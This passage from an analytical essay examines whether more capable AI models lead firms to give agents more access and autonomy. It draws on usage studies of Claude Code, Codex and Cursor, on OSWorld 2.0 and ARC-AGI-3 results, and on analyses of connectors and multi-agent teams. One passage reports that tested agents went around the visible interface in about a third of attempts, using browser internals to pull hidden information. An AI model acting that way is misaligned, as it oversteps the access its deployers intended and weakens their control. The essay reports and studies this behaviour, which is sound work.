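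The argument is also easiest to answer here, because a regulator can require every bank to keep a fallback, so that none is at a disadvantage. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA already expects firms to stress-test their AI systems, maintain fallback options and understand their reliance on any single model. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that regulators feel competitive pressure too, since a country with stricter rules may lose business to its neighbours, and that as governments need voters less, they may listen to them less.

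Critics on the forum LessWrong, where the paper's argument also appeared, replied that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger and could ask how to avoid it. Good advice would help, but a bank manager who understands the calculation still has a reason to close the desk. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give a stronger reason for optimism. They expect more human work to consist of controlling AI, because a poorly controlled system makes too many expensive mistakes to be worth using. Competition would then favour firms that keep people in charge, at least while people still catch mistakes that the AI misses.

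Firms sometimes go back to hiring people after handing work to AI. In 2024, the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later, its chief executive said that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. But Klarna reversed course quickly, while plenty of people still knew how to do the job.

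## Is capability itself the cause?

Between late 2024 and 2026, AI models became much more capable, developers connected them to many more tools, and some firms let them act with less supervision. Over the same period, developers also released better products, MCP made connections easier to build, and users gained experience. Any of these last three changes could have tightened integration even if models had not improved.

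The possible causes should leave different patterns in the data:

| Possible cause | What should happen if it matters |
|---|---|
| Better models | After an unchanged product gets a better model, users connect it to more systems or approve fewer steps by hand. |
| Better products | The same model gets more freedom in one product than in another, and changes to a product are followed by changes in access. |
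| Shared standards | Old and new models gain connections at about the same time, starting with systems that support the standard. |
| Growing trust | The same person gives the same model more freedom over time, while newcomers start out cautious. |
| Lower prices | Use rises after a price cut and falls after a price rise, even if the model stays the same. |
| Investment and fashion | Firms buy access when budgets grow or rivals announce AI projects, and many connections go unused. |

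Several of these can be true at once. For example, a firm may need both a model that can reconcile its accounts and a product that lets the model open them. Arguing about which one was the real cause would then be pointless, but it would still be useful to know what happens when only the model improves.

### How long Claude works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the most detailed public study of how much freedom people give agents. It uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which thousands of customers use to build their own products. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but for the API it can analyse only individual tool calls, which it can't reliably link into sessions.

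Anthropic measured how long Claude worked in Claude Code before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median stayed around 45 seconds over several months, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

The increase was smooth, with no jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that capability wasn't the only cause, because if it were, each release should have produced a jump. It suggests that experienced users had come to trust Claude and give it more ambitious tasks, and that Claude Code itself had improved.

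This inference is weaker than it looks, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi reports a lag of four to six weeks before users of the code editor Cursor took on more complex tasks. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and Opus 4.5 in late November. If users adapted to each model over about six weeks, better models alone could have made the longest runs lengthen smoothly.

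Some programmers noticed a jump. LeadDev quotes Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, calling the November and December model releases a tipping point for AI-written code.

Run length is also a poor measure of authority, since an agent can read files for 45 minutes without changing anything. A more capable model might shorten runs by finishing the same work sooner.

From mid-January, the longest runs became somewhat shorter, even though Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.6, in early February. Anthropic offers two likely reasons, neither related to the model's capability. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from holiday may have replaced their hobby projects with more narrowly defined work.

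### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of its runs, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Apparently, instead of checking every step, they watched for problems and stepped in when they saw one.

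This fits the idea that trust grows with experience, but the heaviest users may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day. These users also used newer models in many of their later sessions, so their experience and the quality of the model increased together. Comparing people who joined before and after a release, at the same number of sessions, would help separate the effects of experience and model quality.

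On the public API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation for the gap is that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users.

Capability could therefore increase authority indirectly. If a better model leads people to try building a compiler, they may approve a smaller share of the steps simply because there are too many to check. But the figures compare different tasks rather than different models, so they don't show that this has happened.

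Of nearly a million tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or required human approval. In 73%, a person appeared to be involved in some way. About 8,000 of the actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

Claude itself made these classifications, and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff might review the agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe them. Some of the riskiest calls probably came from security tests rather than real deployments.

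### Could current models handle more autonomy?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One reason is that the longest runs kept getting longer between model releases, as if users were gradually making use of ability the models already had. Another is that between August and December 2025, Anthropic's staff went from an average of 5.4 interventions per session to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

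Anthropic also compares METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 can complete tasks of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile run, which lasted about 42 minutes. The comparison adds very little because, as Anthropic acknowledges, METR's figure measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs.

The staff figures are better evidence because success rose as supervision fell. But the staff probably received better models and better versions of Claude Code during those months, so the figures can't show how much unused ability any one model had. Anthropic also earns more when customers hand over more work, so it has an interest in finding that they could safely do so.

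If there is an overhang, users haven't yet taken advantage of what the current model can do, so a better one might not lead to more authority straight away. Earlier improvements may still have been necessary, in which case capability could explain most of the difference between the chatbots of 2023 and the agents of 2026 but little of the change from month to month.

### The same model in different products

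If products matter, people should use the same model differently in different products. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, provides such a comparison.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic rated how much freedom Claude had to make decisions on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Claude Code sessions scored on average 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat product and Cowork (an agent for general office work) combined. About a third of the difference arose because people used Claude Code to produce different things, and the rest because they delegated more to it when doing the same kinds of task. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, whereas the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt.

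The product people use seems to matter apart from the model it runs. Opus, the most capable class of Claude models in the comparison, handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations, so better models might explain Claude Code's higher score. But when Anthropic compared only sessions that used Sonnet, a less capable class, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher.

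The product may not account for all of the 0.26 points, because people choose which product to use. Someone who wants to hand over a whole job will probably open Claude Code, while someone who wants to discuss a draft will open the chat window. Anthropic would get a cleaner comparison by randomly assigning similar users to each product. Anthropic's scale also measures how much Claude decides rather than what it can change.

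OpenAI's data show a similar pattern. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), written entirely by OpenAI employees and contractors, examines Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. In the week before 11 June 2026, 60.3% of exchanges in Codex used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% in ChatGPT.

Use of Codex also varied between groups. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex, rather than ChatGPT, produced 99.8% of the text that OpenAI's models generated for OpenAI's own workers, 63.3% for users at other organisations and 16.5% for individuals. They argue that if adoption depended only on capability, people would use agents similarly wherever the same model was available. They think that access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the output all matter.

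OpenAI's staff are unusual in that they know the models well and have no limits on how much they can use them. Even so, the company's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January 2026. By early April, Codex produced about 20% of their AI output, and within another month about 75%. During this period, OpenAI was running training sessions and encouraging staff to use Codex throughout their work. The tools were also improving, so the training may not explain all of the increase.

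Even among people who use the same product, habits differ widely. In Cursor's usage data, 86.6% of the most engaged 1% of users started a conversation while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of users between the median and the 90th percentile. The most engaged users might have learned to manage several agents through practice, or might have had more work they could divide up.

### Models improved while automated use fell

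The Economic Index found that people did not always delegate more after models improved, which makes it harder to defend the claim that capability itself causes tighter integration.

Anthropic classifies a conversation as automated if the user gives Claude a task with little further input, or mostly passes back corrections. It classifies a conversation as augmented if the user works through the task with Claude, learns from it or asks it to check something. In the January edition, Anthropic (2026) found that the automated share on Claude.ai, its website for ordinary users, fell four percentage points between August and November 2025, to 45%. The share of "directive" conversations, in which people give an instruction and Claude completes it with minimal discussion, had risen from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. By November it had fallen to 32%, although Anthropic had released Sonnet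 4.5 since August.

New features may have contributed to the fall. Anthropic had added file creation, memory that persists between conversations, and reusable instructions called Skills. These features may have encouraged users to develop work together with Claude. Anthropic still sees a longer-term trend towards automation, because the automated share remained above the 41% recorded in January 2025. That conclusion is based on very few observations, and the August figure now looks unusually high.

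The March edition covers a week in February 2026, after the release of Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2026) reports that augmented use rose slightly on Claude.ai and automated use fell sharply on the API. Claude.ai users also gave Claude a little more autonomy. Augmented use and autonomy can rise together because a person may discuss a project with Claude at length and still leave most of the decisions to it. Neither measure records whether Claude could change an outside system.

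Claude.ai's users were changing as well. Between November and February, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on holiday. Many programmers were moving to Claude Code, which Anthropic counts as part of its API traffic. A change in the mix of users can shift an average even if no one behaves differently. Suppose experienced users let an agent act without approval in 40% of sessions and newcomers in 20%. If newcomers go from half of all sessions to three-quarters, the average falls from 30% to 25%. If a better model were released in the same month, it would look as if the model had led users to give agents less authority.

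Experience also seems to have different effects in different products. On Claude.ai, people who had signed up at least six months earlier were more likely to work on a task over several rounds and less likely to hand it over with a single instruction. In Claude Code, experienced users approved fewer of the agent's actions by hand. These findings are compatible, since a programmer can let the agent edit files freely and still discuss the result with it. But they mean that growing trust doesn't always make people less involved in the AI's work.

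### Standards, prices and fashion

The rapid growth in MCP tools is consistent with the idea that a shared standard increased agents' reach. A clear test would compare systems that support MCP with similar systems that don't, and check whether old models gained access to the MCP systems as quickly as new models did.

The evidence on prices mostly concerns how much people use models, not what they connect them to. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) examined OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models. Its weekly traffic rose from 0.53 trillion tokens (small pieces of text) in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share that went to closed models from the four leading labs fell from 64% to 23%. Traffic to those models grew nearly fortyfold, but traffic to other models, many of them cheaper, grew faster. If customers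 cared only about capability, the strongest models would probably have kept more of the market.

Customers don't always move to a better model when they can, either. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes research by the economist Andrey Fradkin and co-authors on the same marketplace. Claude Sonnet 3.7 took users from its predecessor, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gained users quickly without drawing many from rival models. But older models often kept users after a newer one arrived, even though OpenRouter makes switching very easy. Some users may have built their software around an older model's behaviour, or may not have thought a new one was worth testing.

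A rise in prices is a better test of whether low prices cause integration than a fall, because models rarely get worse at the same time. Jellyfish's *What 800 Companies Tell Us About AI-assisted Engineering* reports that suppliers of models and coding tools began cutting subsidies and raising prices in the second quarter of 2026. Jellyfish sells software that tracks engineering teams, so it benefits when companies worry about this spending. If low prices had been the main cause of integration, some firms should have removed agents from their systems afterwards. A fall in usage alone wouldn't show that they had, because a firm can halve its use of an agent and keep every connection and permission.

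Fashion would help explain why, in Deloitte's surveys, workers' access to approved AI tools grew faster than their daily use of them. It would explain less well why people who already use an agent heavily stop approving its actions one by one. An executive can order staff to adopt Claude Code, but the person who has to fix the mistakes usually decides whether to turn on auto-approval.

### What Anthropic's data can show

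Anthropic's records are good evidence that agents' freedom depends on more than the model. People with different amounts of experience give Claude different permissions, and the same class of model has more freedom in one Anthropic product than in others. These comparisons might exaggerate the effects of experience and product design, but both very likely matter.

They are much weaker evidence about how large a part capability plays. Anthropic released models, changed its products and gained users in the same months, and nobody outside the company can examine the conversations to separate the effects of these changes. Its data also leave out firms that considered an agent and refused to connect it. If a better model led some of those firms to connect one, they would enter the data as inexperienced users and might lower average autonomy. People also use Claude Code mostly for programming,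 where they can test the output and undo most mistakes, so trust might grow more slowly in a hospital.

### How to test the causal claim

A company that sells an agent to 1,000 businesses could run a much better test by giving a new, more capable model to half of them, chosen at random, six months before the rest. The product, price and default permissions would stay the same, and the company wouldn't tell customers which model they had. Assigning whole businesses is better than assigning individual users, because colleagues share settings and copy one another's habits.

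The researchers would then record how many systems each customer connected and what share of changes the agent made without approval. Suppose that share rises from 30% to 42% among customers with the better model, and from 30% to 37% among the others. The estimated effect of the better model is

(42 − 30) − (37 − 30) = 5 percentage points.

The other seven points would have come from experience, fashion and anything else that affected both groups. This calculation, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the better model. Random assignment makes that assumption reasonable.

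The test would have to run for months. Cursor's users took four to six weeks to change what they asked for, and a firm's security team might take much longer to approve a new connection. A six-week trial could miss an effect because people had not yet had time to respond.

Product design could also hide an effect of capability, because customers can't use auto-approval if the product doesn't offer it, however good the model becomes. The company could therefore create four groups, one for each combination of old or new model and old or new product. If authority rose only in the group with the new model and the new product, both would be necessary for the increase.

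People also act on what they believe about a model, which may differ from how good it is. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose between doing a task themselves and giving it to an AI. Before each choice, the researchers recorded how accurate the participant expected the AI to be, and they separately accounted for whether it had been right the previous time. A trial with real customers could do the same. If users gave more authority to any model described as new, even an old one under a new name, marketing would explain the increase better than capability.

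### The nearest studies so far

None of the available studies of real customers combines this design with a measure of integration. The closest is probably a study by Cursor and Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago, which Melas-Kyriazi describes. They followed developers at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026, a period that included the releases of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Average weekly messages per user rose by 44%. Low-complexity messages rose by 22% and high-complexity messages by 68%, with most of the high-complexity increase in the final six weeks.

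The order of events fits the causal claim, since users first did more of the same work and then gave the AI harder tasks. Messages about software architecture, which often involves several systems, rose by 52%. But Cursor's account doesn't describe a comparison group that kept the older models. Cursor also released a new interface and its own model, Composer, in October 2025, during the study. And a developer can send more messages to an agent without giving it any new access.

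*Demand for LLMs* (2025), a study of customers' choices around model releases, explains that researchers without a comparison group must assume that nothing else of similar importance happened at the same time and that the release didn't change who was using the platform. The first assumption is doubtful for Cursor because of its new interface. The second is hard to check from the summary of the Cursor study, though it helps that the study followed the same 500 companies.

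Other studies have compared products or whole generations of tools. Cursor cites a University of Chicago study in which companies merged 39% more pull requests (proposed changes to code) after its agent became the default. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used difference-in-differences to study open-source projects that adopted Cursor. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched developers who used AI with similar developers who didn't. They found that the number of code changes developers recorded increased by a cumulative 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But the later tools had both better models and more freedom to act, so this comparison can't separate the two. The study also measured how much code people wrote, not how closely they connected the AI to other systems.

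Comparing models within one product holds the interface constant. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that Cursor users accept more of the code from expensive models than from cheap ones. This is consistent with people relying more on better models, but they may also choose different models for different jobs. On Claude.ai, for instance, paying users chose Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones.

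Organisations sometimes have to change models for reasons unrelated to quality, as when President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's models. Such changes could serve as natural experiments. If an agency moved to a weaker model and brought back approval steps, it had probably granted the earlier permissions because the old model was more capable. If it kept the same permissions, habit or the design of its software would be a better explanation.

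## Do more capable models need less connection work?

An employee who needs to use a new expense system gets a login, opens the page and reads the labels. Nobody writes code to connect her to it. If a model could use software the way she does, firms wouldn't have to build a separate link to each system, and connection work would shrink as models improved. The idea of an AI that joins a firm like a remote worker depends on models being able to use software this way.

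The argument that more capable models need less connection work is that computer use (operating software through the screen, mouse and keyboard) will replace special connectors, and that a model that can plan and remember well won't need an elaborate harness. Cosmic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) makes similar claims about the model of that name, saying it needs less scaffolding to navigate real interfaces and can do visual tasks that used to require purpose-built tools. Cosmic sells software for AI workflows, so tests of the models are better evidence than its claims.

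A better model can also reduce connection work by writing the connector, as coding agents already do for many MCP servers.

### Two ways to file an expense claim

Suppose an employee asks an agent to claim back a £140 hotel bill. Through an API, the process looks like this:

1. Before the first claim, an engineer registers the agent with the expense system, obtains a credential and describes a tool that creates claims. The tool needs an employee number, a date, an amount, a category and a receipt.
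2. The model reads the receipt and writes a tool call with those values.
3. The harness sends the request. The expense system returns a claim number, or rejects the request and gives a reason, such as a missing category.
4. The model corrects the request if necessary and gives the employee the claim number.

With computer use, the agent files the claim on the same web page as everyone else:

1. Someone gives the agent a browser, often on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), and logs it in to the expense site.
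2. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model.
3. The model finds the "New claim" button in the image and replies with an action, such as a click 840 pixels across and 310 down.
4. The harness makes the click, waits for the page to change and takes another screenshot.
5. They repeat this for every field, menu and upload until the model clicks "Submit" and reads the confirmation.

Computer use still needs tools. In the tests for *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), an MCP server inside the virtual machine did the clicking, typing and dragging. But the same few screen tools work with almost any program, whereas the claim tool works only with the expense system.

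| | API | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up effort | An engineer builds and maintains a link to each system | Each system needs little more than a login |
| Cost per run | A few short requests | Often dozens of screenshots, which the model has to interpret |
| Typical failures | The system rejects a request, or the link breaks when the API changes | The model clicks the wrong place, or the page changes before the click |
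| Limits on access | The firm can allow particular actions | The agent can usually do whatever the login allows |

The cheaper method depends on how many claims there are. Suppose a connector costs $5,000 to build and 10 cents per claim to run, while computer use costs $50 to set up and $2 per claim (invented figures). The connector becomes cheaper after

(5,000 − 50)/(2 − 0.10) ≈ 2,600 claims.

If a better model cuts the cost of computer use to 50 cents per claim, the connector pays for itself after about 12,400 claims. But if a coding agent can build the connector for $500 and computer use still costs $2 per claim, it pays for itself after about 240. Better models make both methods cheaper, so they don't necessarily make APIs obsolete.

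Computer use makes access harder to limit. An engineer can give an API credential permission to create draft claims and nothing else. An agent that works through a manager's login may also be able to approve other people's claims. The firm can create a restricted account for the agent, or have the harness ask for confirmation before the agent submits anything, but setting up and testing those limits is also connection work.

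### OSWorld 2.0

Computer use saves little if the agent often gets the claim wrong. Agents seem to have become good at short tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a checked version of the original OSWorld benchmark, where the typical task takes a person about two minutes. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and its collaborators, has 108 much longer tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours.

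One of these tasks is an expense claim. The agent has to follow a PDF guide, use an old reimbursement website, and match receipts in an email account against charges in a bank account. It must also find the employee's details in an earlier claim and ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence. A new email can arrive while the agent is working and change what it should claim.

The researchers built their own copies of 31 web services, such as email, banking and team chat, so that the sites wouldn't change between tests or block the agents. A simulated user answers the agents' questions. At the end of each task, a program checks the state of the files and websites against an average of about 27 checkpoints. Language models judge what a program can't easily check, such as whether an email suits its context, but these judgments make up only about 12% of the total score.

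There are two ways to score the results. Epoch AI explains that full completion requires an agent to pass every checkpoint in a task. The partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed. An agent that files an expense claim under the wrong account code might therefore receive most of the partial credit, even though the finance department would send the claim back.

In June 2026, the best agent, Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. It cost about $72 per attempt, or about $350 per completed task. GPT-5.5 completed only 13.0%, but at about $25 per attempt it cost less than $200 per completed task. All the models with results broken down by task length failed every task that takes a person more than about 2 hours 45 minutes.

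*OSWorld 2.0* attributes most failures to losing track of the task rather than to basic problems with using the screen or writing code. In the expense claim, Opus 4.7 carried much of the evidence through a long series of screen actions, but got details of the daily allowance and attachments wrong before submitting the claim. An API might not have helped, because an agent that forgets the daily allowance can also put the wrong amount in a tool call. The low scores therefore show that agents are unreliable at long office tasks, but they don't show how much of this is due to using the screen.

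Some failures do come from operating the screen. In a hotel-booking task, an advertisement keeps moving around the page, and by the time the agent clicks the close button, the button is somewhere else. People close such pop-ups without thinking. Among the tasks that take people less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the agents, and 44% were hard. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) also found that various models still fail in part through misplaced clicks. It tracked more than 2,800 intermediate goals across over 300 tasks. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on the original OSWorld.

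### Better scores since June

Steel's leaderboard collects published OSWorld 2.0 results. As of late November 2026, the highest full-completion score without known changes to the test was 32.0%, which Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 achieved in Meta's own testing. Snorkel AI, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 in the table below, helped create OSWorld 2.0.

| Model | Who ran the test | Partial score | Full completion |
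|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab and collaborators | 54.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 62.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 68.3% | 31.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 66.9% | 32.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, on tasks that work offline | 72.6% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 77.9% | 41.7% |

The 72.6% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is a partial score, so comparing it with the 20.6% from June would wrongly suggest that agents had become three or four times as good. Even partial scores aren't comparable if the tests differ. Opus 5 has partial scores of 68.3% from Snorkel, 70.2% on the offline tasks and 70.6% from Anthropic. Vellum, a software company that summarised the launch of Fable 5.1, gives Opus 5 a partial score of 75.4% and a full-completion score of 39.6%, apparently with Anthropic's modifications. That full-completion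 score is about eight points higher than Snorkel's. If the modifications explain the difference, Fable 5.1 would complete about a third of the tasks under the usual conditions.

Costs have probably fallen too. Simular, another company that helped to create the benchmark, reports that its agent fully completes 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, or about $56 per completed task. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. However, only about a third of the public tasks in that test rely mainly on graphical software.

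For short, routine jobs, these results support the first part of the argument, because agents can often do such jobs through the screen without a special connector. For longer jobs, a firm would still need someone to check the work, since even the best agents fail to complete about two-thirds of the tasks. Agents may also do worse outside Ubuntu, the operating system OSWorld 2.0 uses. *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks* (Ellis, 2026) describes a newer benchmark that also covers Windows, macOS, phones and the web, and reports significant gaps in how well agents perform on different platforms.

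### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The second part of the argument, that better models need simpler harnesses, has a counterexample in ARC-AGI-3. This is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results from the same day in September 2026: 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one called the Provider Adapter.

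The standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets the model choose notes to carry forward. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published two months earlier, reports that the harness also discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters. Astra therefore had to rely on its notes to keep track of its earlier thinking.

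The Provider Adapter keeps the private reasoning between moves. When the record gets too long, the adapter also summarises the earlier part, which OpenAI calls compaction. At the same "max" reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. (The 99.9% score came from the slightly lower "high" setting.) Using the adapter also cost less, about $17,000 instead of $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

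A very capable model can therefore still do much worse when its harness handles memory badly. But the better model made a larger difference than the better harness did, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the standard harness, 55 points less than Astra with the same harness. Many people compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes the effects of the model and the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own earlier coverage did this too.

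It's less clear whether better models depend less on their harnesses. If they did, Astra, the stronger model, should have gained less than Sol from OpenAI's two settings. Instead, OpenAI found that Astra gained 36 points while Sol gained 25, rising from 13.3% to 38.3%. However, Sol was scored on the public games and Astra on a mostly private set, and Sol had much more room to improve relative to its starting score.

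The gap is also little evidence of how much work it takes to connect an agent to a particular company's software. Neither harness connected Astra to an outside system, and OpenAI says the settings weren't specific to ARC-AGI-3. Any developer can turn them on through its API. One company builds the memory system and thousands of customers can use it, whereas a link to a firm's expense system may be useful only to that firm.

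Astra can also build some of its own harness. In another test, ARC Prize gave it a sandbox, an isolated place to run code. While playing a maze game, Astra wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. No developer had to write these programs, though ARC Prize still had to provide the sandbox.

### When a capable agent is stuck in one place

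A harness can tie an agent to a single environment. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, seven finalist teams built agents that find software bugs, prove they are real and write patches. All seven published their code, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months later the systems were still largely unusable outside the original teams. The winning system, ATLANTIS, needed over 20 virtual machines and relied on a cloud environment that closed after the competition.

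Chin and colleagues built a common interface that runs on local computers. Any system that supports it can work on more than 1,000 projects without custom set-up for each. After they moved ATLANTIS onto the interface, ATLANTIS found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. In this case, a shared standard rather than a more capable model removed most of the connection work.

### Why extra tools can make an agent worse

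If tools become very easy to connect, a firm might give its agent every tool available. Microsoft researchers warned in 2025 that tools that work well separately can make an agent slower, more expensive or less successful when it has them all at once, a problem they called tool-space interference.

Their example is an agent system that can reach GitHub through a browser, a command line or an MCP server, and has to choose between them at every step. If the agent switches to another version of the code in the browser, the command line stays on the old version, so the agent may edit the wrong files. Permission to use the MCP server also doesn't log the agent in to the website.

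The researchers also examined 1,470 MCP servers and found simpler causes of confusion:

- **Names.** They found 775 tools with clashing names. Thirty-two servers had a tool called "search".
- **Long replies.** Half the tools they tested returned 98 tokens or fewer, but one returned an average of 557,766, more than GPT-5 can read at once.
- **Unclear errors.** Of 5,983 replies that servers hadn't marked as errors, a language model judged that 3,536 actually described one. One search tool replied only "error: job".

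Microsoft cites other studies in which large sets of tools reduced performance by up to 85% for some models, and very long replies by up to 91%. These are worst cases, and the models are now old. At the time, OpenAI advised offering a model fewer than 20 tools at once.

Newer models seem to be hindered less by having too many tool descriptions in view. In November 2025, Anthropic published internal tests with large tool libraries. Claude Opus 4 scored 49% when it read every description in advance and 74% when it could search for the tools it needed. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 79.5% and 88.1%, so search still helped, but by 8.6 points instead of 25.

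The evidence for late-2026 models is indirect. On OpenAI's test of finding details in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol 73.8%, so long replies should confuse Astra less. The test doesn't measure whether Astra can choose well between three ways to reach GitHub. In *OSWorld 2.0*, MiniMax M3 wavered most between code and the screen and scored zero on 45% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 mostly used code and scored zero on 19%. MiniMax M3 is also a weaker model, so its indecision may be a symptom of that weakness rather than the cause of its zero scores. A direct test would give the same 2026 model the same tasks with 10, 100 and 1,000 tools.

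### Cheaper connections, and more of them

In an invented example, a firm needs 40 hours to connect an agent to each system, so it connects only the ten most useful ones, which takes 400 hours. If better models and standards cut the work to two hours per system, another 90 systems might become worth connecting. The firm would then spend 200 hours connecting 100 systems. Work per system would fall by 95% and total work by half, while the agent would reach ten times as many systems. If the firm connected 300 systems, total work would rise to 600 hours.

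Connections that take less work to build can also give agents more authority, because restricting permissions takes effort. An engineer who builds an API tool has to decide which actions to include. Someone who logs an agent in to a website can skip that decision, and the agent can then do anything the user's account allows. The firm could still require approval before each submission, but it would have to add that control separately.

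The visible page doesn't reliably limit what an agent can do either. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 went around the visible interface in about a third of their attempts, for example by using the browser's internal functions to extract information that the page didn't display. More capable models may behave better. On OpenAI's internal test of risky computer use, bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for Astra. Better behavior would make a login with broad access less dangerous, but it wouldn't reduce what the agent can do with that login.

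Firms may also find these connections harder to count. A security team can list the API credentials it has issued, but if an agent files an expense claim through an employee's login, the expense system may record only that the employee filed it. A firm could therefore list fewer connectors than it did a year earlier, even though its agents use far more of its software.

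## Do more capable systems rely more on other AI systems?

The outside systems an agent connects to can include other agents. A coding agent might have a second agent test its changes, and a customer's agent might place an order with a shop's agent. It isn't clear whether better models lead to more of these connections, because a better model could direct more agents or manage without them.

### Many services or one strong model

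Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected many AI systems to work together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that very advanced AI could take the form of a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some services would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually cover almost any task without one agent controlling everything. In the essay *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), he proposed using several very capable systems to check one another, with some suggesting plans and others looking for faults.

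The opposite expectation is that one strong model will replace a team of weaker ones. An agent that does a whole job remembers everything it has seen, whereas the members of a team have to share information through messages, which leave things out. Weak models might make up for this by catching each other's mistakes, but that helps less as models improve and make fewer mistakes.

These views conflict less than they seem to. One language model can perform every service in Drexler's collection if it gets different instructions for each. Drexler also favors dividing the work partly because bounded systems are easier to control, which could make a team worth having even if it scored no better. But if teams are also supposed to be more capable, their advantage should last as models improve.

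### Single agents against teams

The most systematic test is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues, which later appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It compares five arrangements:

- A single agent does all the work.
- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers together without checking them.
- In a centralised team, a lead agent hands out parts of the task and checks the results.
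- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task and try to agree.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but the others can also message each other.

Kim and colleagues tested each arrangement with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations. Single agents and teams had the same tools and instructions, and about the same number of tokens to use. Without similar token limits, a team could outperform a single agent simply by doing more work.

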